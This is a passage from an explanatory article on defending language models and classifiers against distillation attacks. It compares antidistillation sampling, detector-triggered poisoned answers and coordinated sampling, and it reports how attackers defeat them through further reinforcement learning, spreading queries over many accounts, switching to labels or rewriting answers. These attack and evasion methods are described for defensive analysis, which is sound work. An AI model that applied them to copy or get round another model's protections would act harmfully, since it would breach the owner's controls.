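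| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 times |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by about five points and the student's by 23 when the student weighted all answers equally. When the student adapted, the same loss in the teacher's accuracy lowered the student's by only five points. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) calls this one-for-one rate the break-even point, because a company could do as well by releasing a worse model.

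The results on MATH, a harder set of problems, were less clear. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by only 0.6 points and the adaptive student's by about two, but the student's accuracy varied by about that much between training runs. The student in these tests only reweighted answers it already had. An attacker who also retried questions would presumably recover more accuracy.

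Product-of-Experts shows why honest users lose along with the attacker. For each token, it combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a small stand-in model. If the teacher gives the better of two tokens a 90% chance and the small model gives it 50%, the setting used on GSM8K reduces the chance to 68%. The method weakens the teacher's output most where the teacher is much better than the small model, which is where a copier has the most to learn. A customer would pay for the larger model because of that same advantage.

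Further training can remove the remaining advantage. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a serious competitor would keep training after distillation. They trained students on answers from a teacher that used antidistillation sampling, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. At settings that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30% relative to normal, the students caught up with a student trained on unaltered answers. Only a setting that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 86% did lasting damage to the students, and nobody would buy a service that inaccurate.

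They also tested the summaries that companies now show instead of full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, students trained with the help of summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini did about as well as students trained on the full reasoning. All the students were small models and the tasks were mathematical, so the result may not carry over to the largest models. But it suggests that a summary that explains an answer well enough for a customer may also be enough to teach a student.

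### Defences that try to spare honest users

*DistillGuard* (2026) compares nine defences that alter a model's output and finds none that protects the model well without making it much less useful to users. It argues that protection is hard because distillation copies the relationship between questions and answers, which is also what customers pay for. Newer defences try to exploit some other difference between copiers and customers.

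Ullah and Khojasteh adapted antidistillation sampling to image classifiers. Their method alters the scores in each reply but limits the change so that the highest-scoring label always stays the same. Customers who need only the label lose nothing. Student models trained on the altered scores lost 29.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of photographs. Without the limit, doing the same damage to student models would have lowered the classifier's own accuracy by 22 to 33 points.

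Like the earlier defences that distort only the scores, this one does not stop an attacker who uses the labels instead. Students trained on the labels did up to 29.7 points better than those trained on the altered scores.

In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) alter the answers for users whom a detector has flagged. Those users get replies in a changing mixture of styles, with heavy jargon, digressions or false starts, while everyone else gets the normal answer. The service doesn't announce the change, so a copier may spend a lot of money on poor training material before noticing. In their main tests, the altered replies reduced the accuracy of student models trained on them by roughly 6% to 12%.

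The effect was strong only when at least 75% of the training answers were altered. At 50% or less, the students did about as well as with no defence. A network of accounts could therefore defeat the method if the detector missed half of the network's traffic. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also found that a capable language model could rewrite the altered answers into good training material.

They did not measure the harm to honest users whom the detector flags by mistake, who could far outnumber the attackers. Unlike users whose accounts are closed, these users would not know to appeal, because they would just think the model had become long-winded. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) adds that detection is expensive, because a company has to search an enormous number of requests for unusual patterns, and attackers change their methods in response.

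*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) coordinates the random choices in answers to different accounts, without needing to identify anyone. Suppose a model would give one answer to a question half the time and a different answer the other half. If 100 accounts ask, about 50 would normally get each answer. If the service makes one random choice for all of them, they all get the same answer, and an attacker who controls them learns no more than from a single account. Each user still has a 50% chance of either answer.

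This method is aimed at campaigns that spread their queries over thousands of accounts, and it weakened distillation in experiments on images and text. But the service has to decide which questions are similar enough to share a random choice, as it does with fixed noise. The method also makes little difference when the model already gives almost everyone the same answer, as with a well-known fact. No single user loses anything, but users who compare answers do. Two doctors who ask the same question separately may take matching replies as confirmation, even though both replies come from the same random choice.

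### Where honest and hostile needs differ

The table compares four services by how far the needs of honest users and attackers differ.

| Service | What an honest user needs | What an attacker needs | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring for a contest | A rough score for a few entries | Small differences between many scores | Precision and number of queries |
| Image classifier used for its labels | The correct label | The scores, for a cheaper copy | Precision, until the attacker settles for labels |
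| Chatbot that solves maths problems | Full solutions to some problems | Full solutions to thousands of problems | Number of queries |
| Chatbot that knows about poisons | A few accurate facts | The same few facts | Only who is asking, and why |

Contestants can still use coarser answers, as can statisticians working with large totals, even when the noise is about √n. Spoiling the maths chatbot's solutions would harm honest users as well as attackers, but a student with 50 problems needs fewer solutions than a company training a model. The most promising place to intervene is therefore the total number of solutions an attacker collects across accounts. Javaheri and colleagues similarly doubt that any defence applied to single answers can work, because a researcher and a copier may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would harm both. They recommend looking for patterns across batches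 of related queries, but acknowledge that this is hard to do in real time when the queries come from many accounts.

Counting queries does not distinguish the pharmacist from the poisoner, because each might ask only three questions about poisons. The company can answer both or refuse both, and anything in between, such as randomised response, gives each of them the same fraction of what they want. To treat them differently, the company has to know something about them that is not in the questions.

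Refusing both honest users and attackers can still be reasonable if the subject is narrow and the danger is great. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards stop it from answering cybersecurity questions. Those safeguards reportedly prevented a rival developer from using the model's answers to improve the hacking skills of the rival's own model. They also block engineers who want to protect their own systems.
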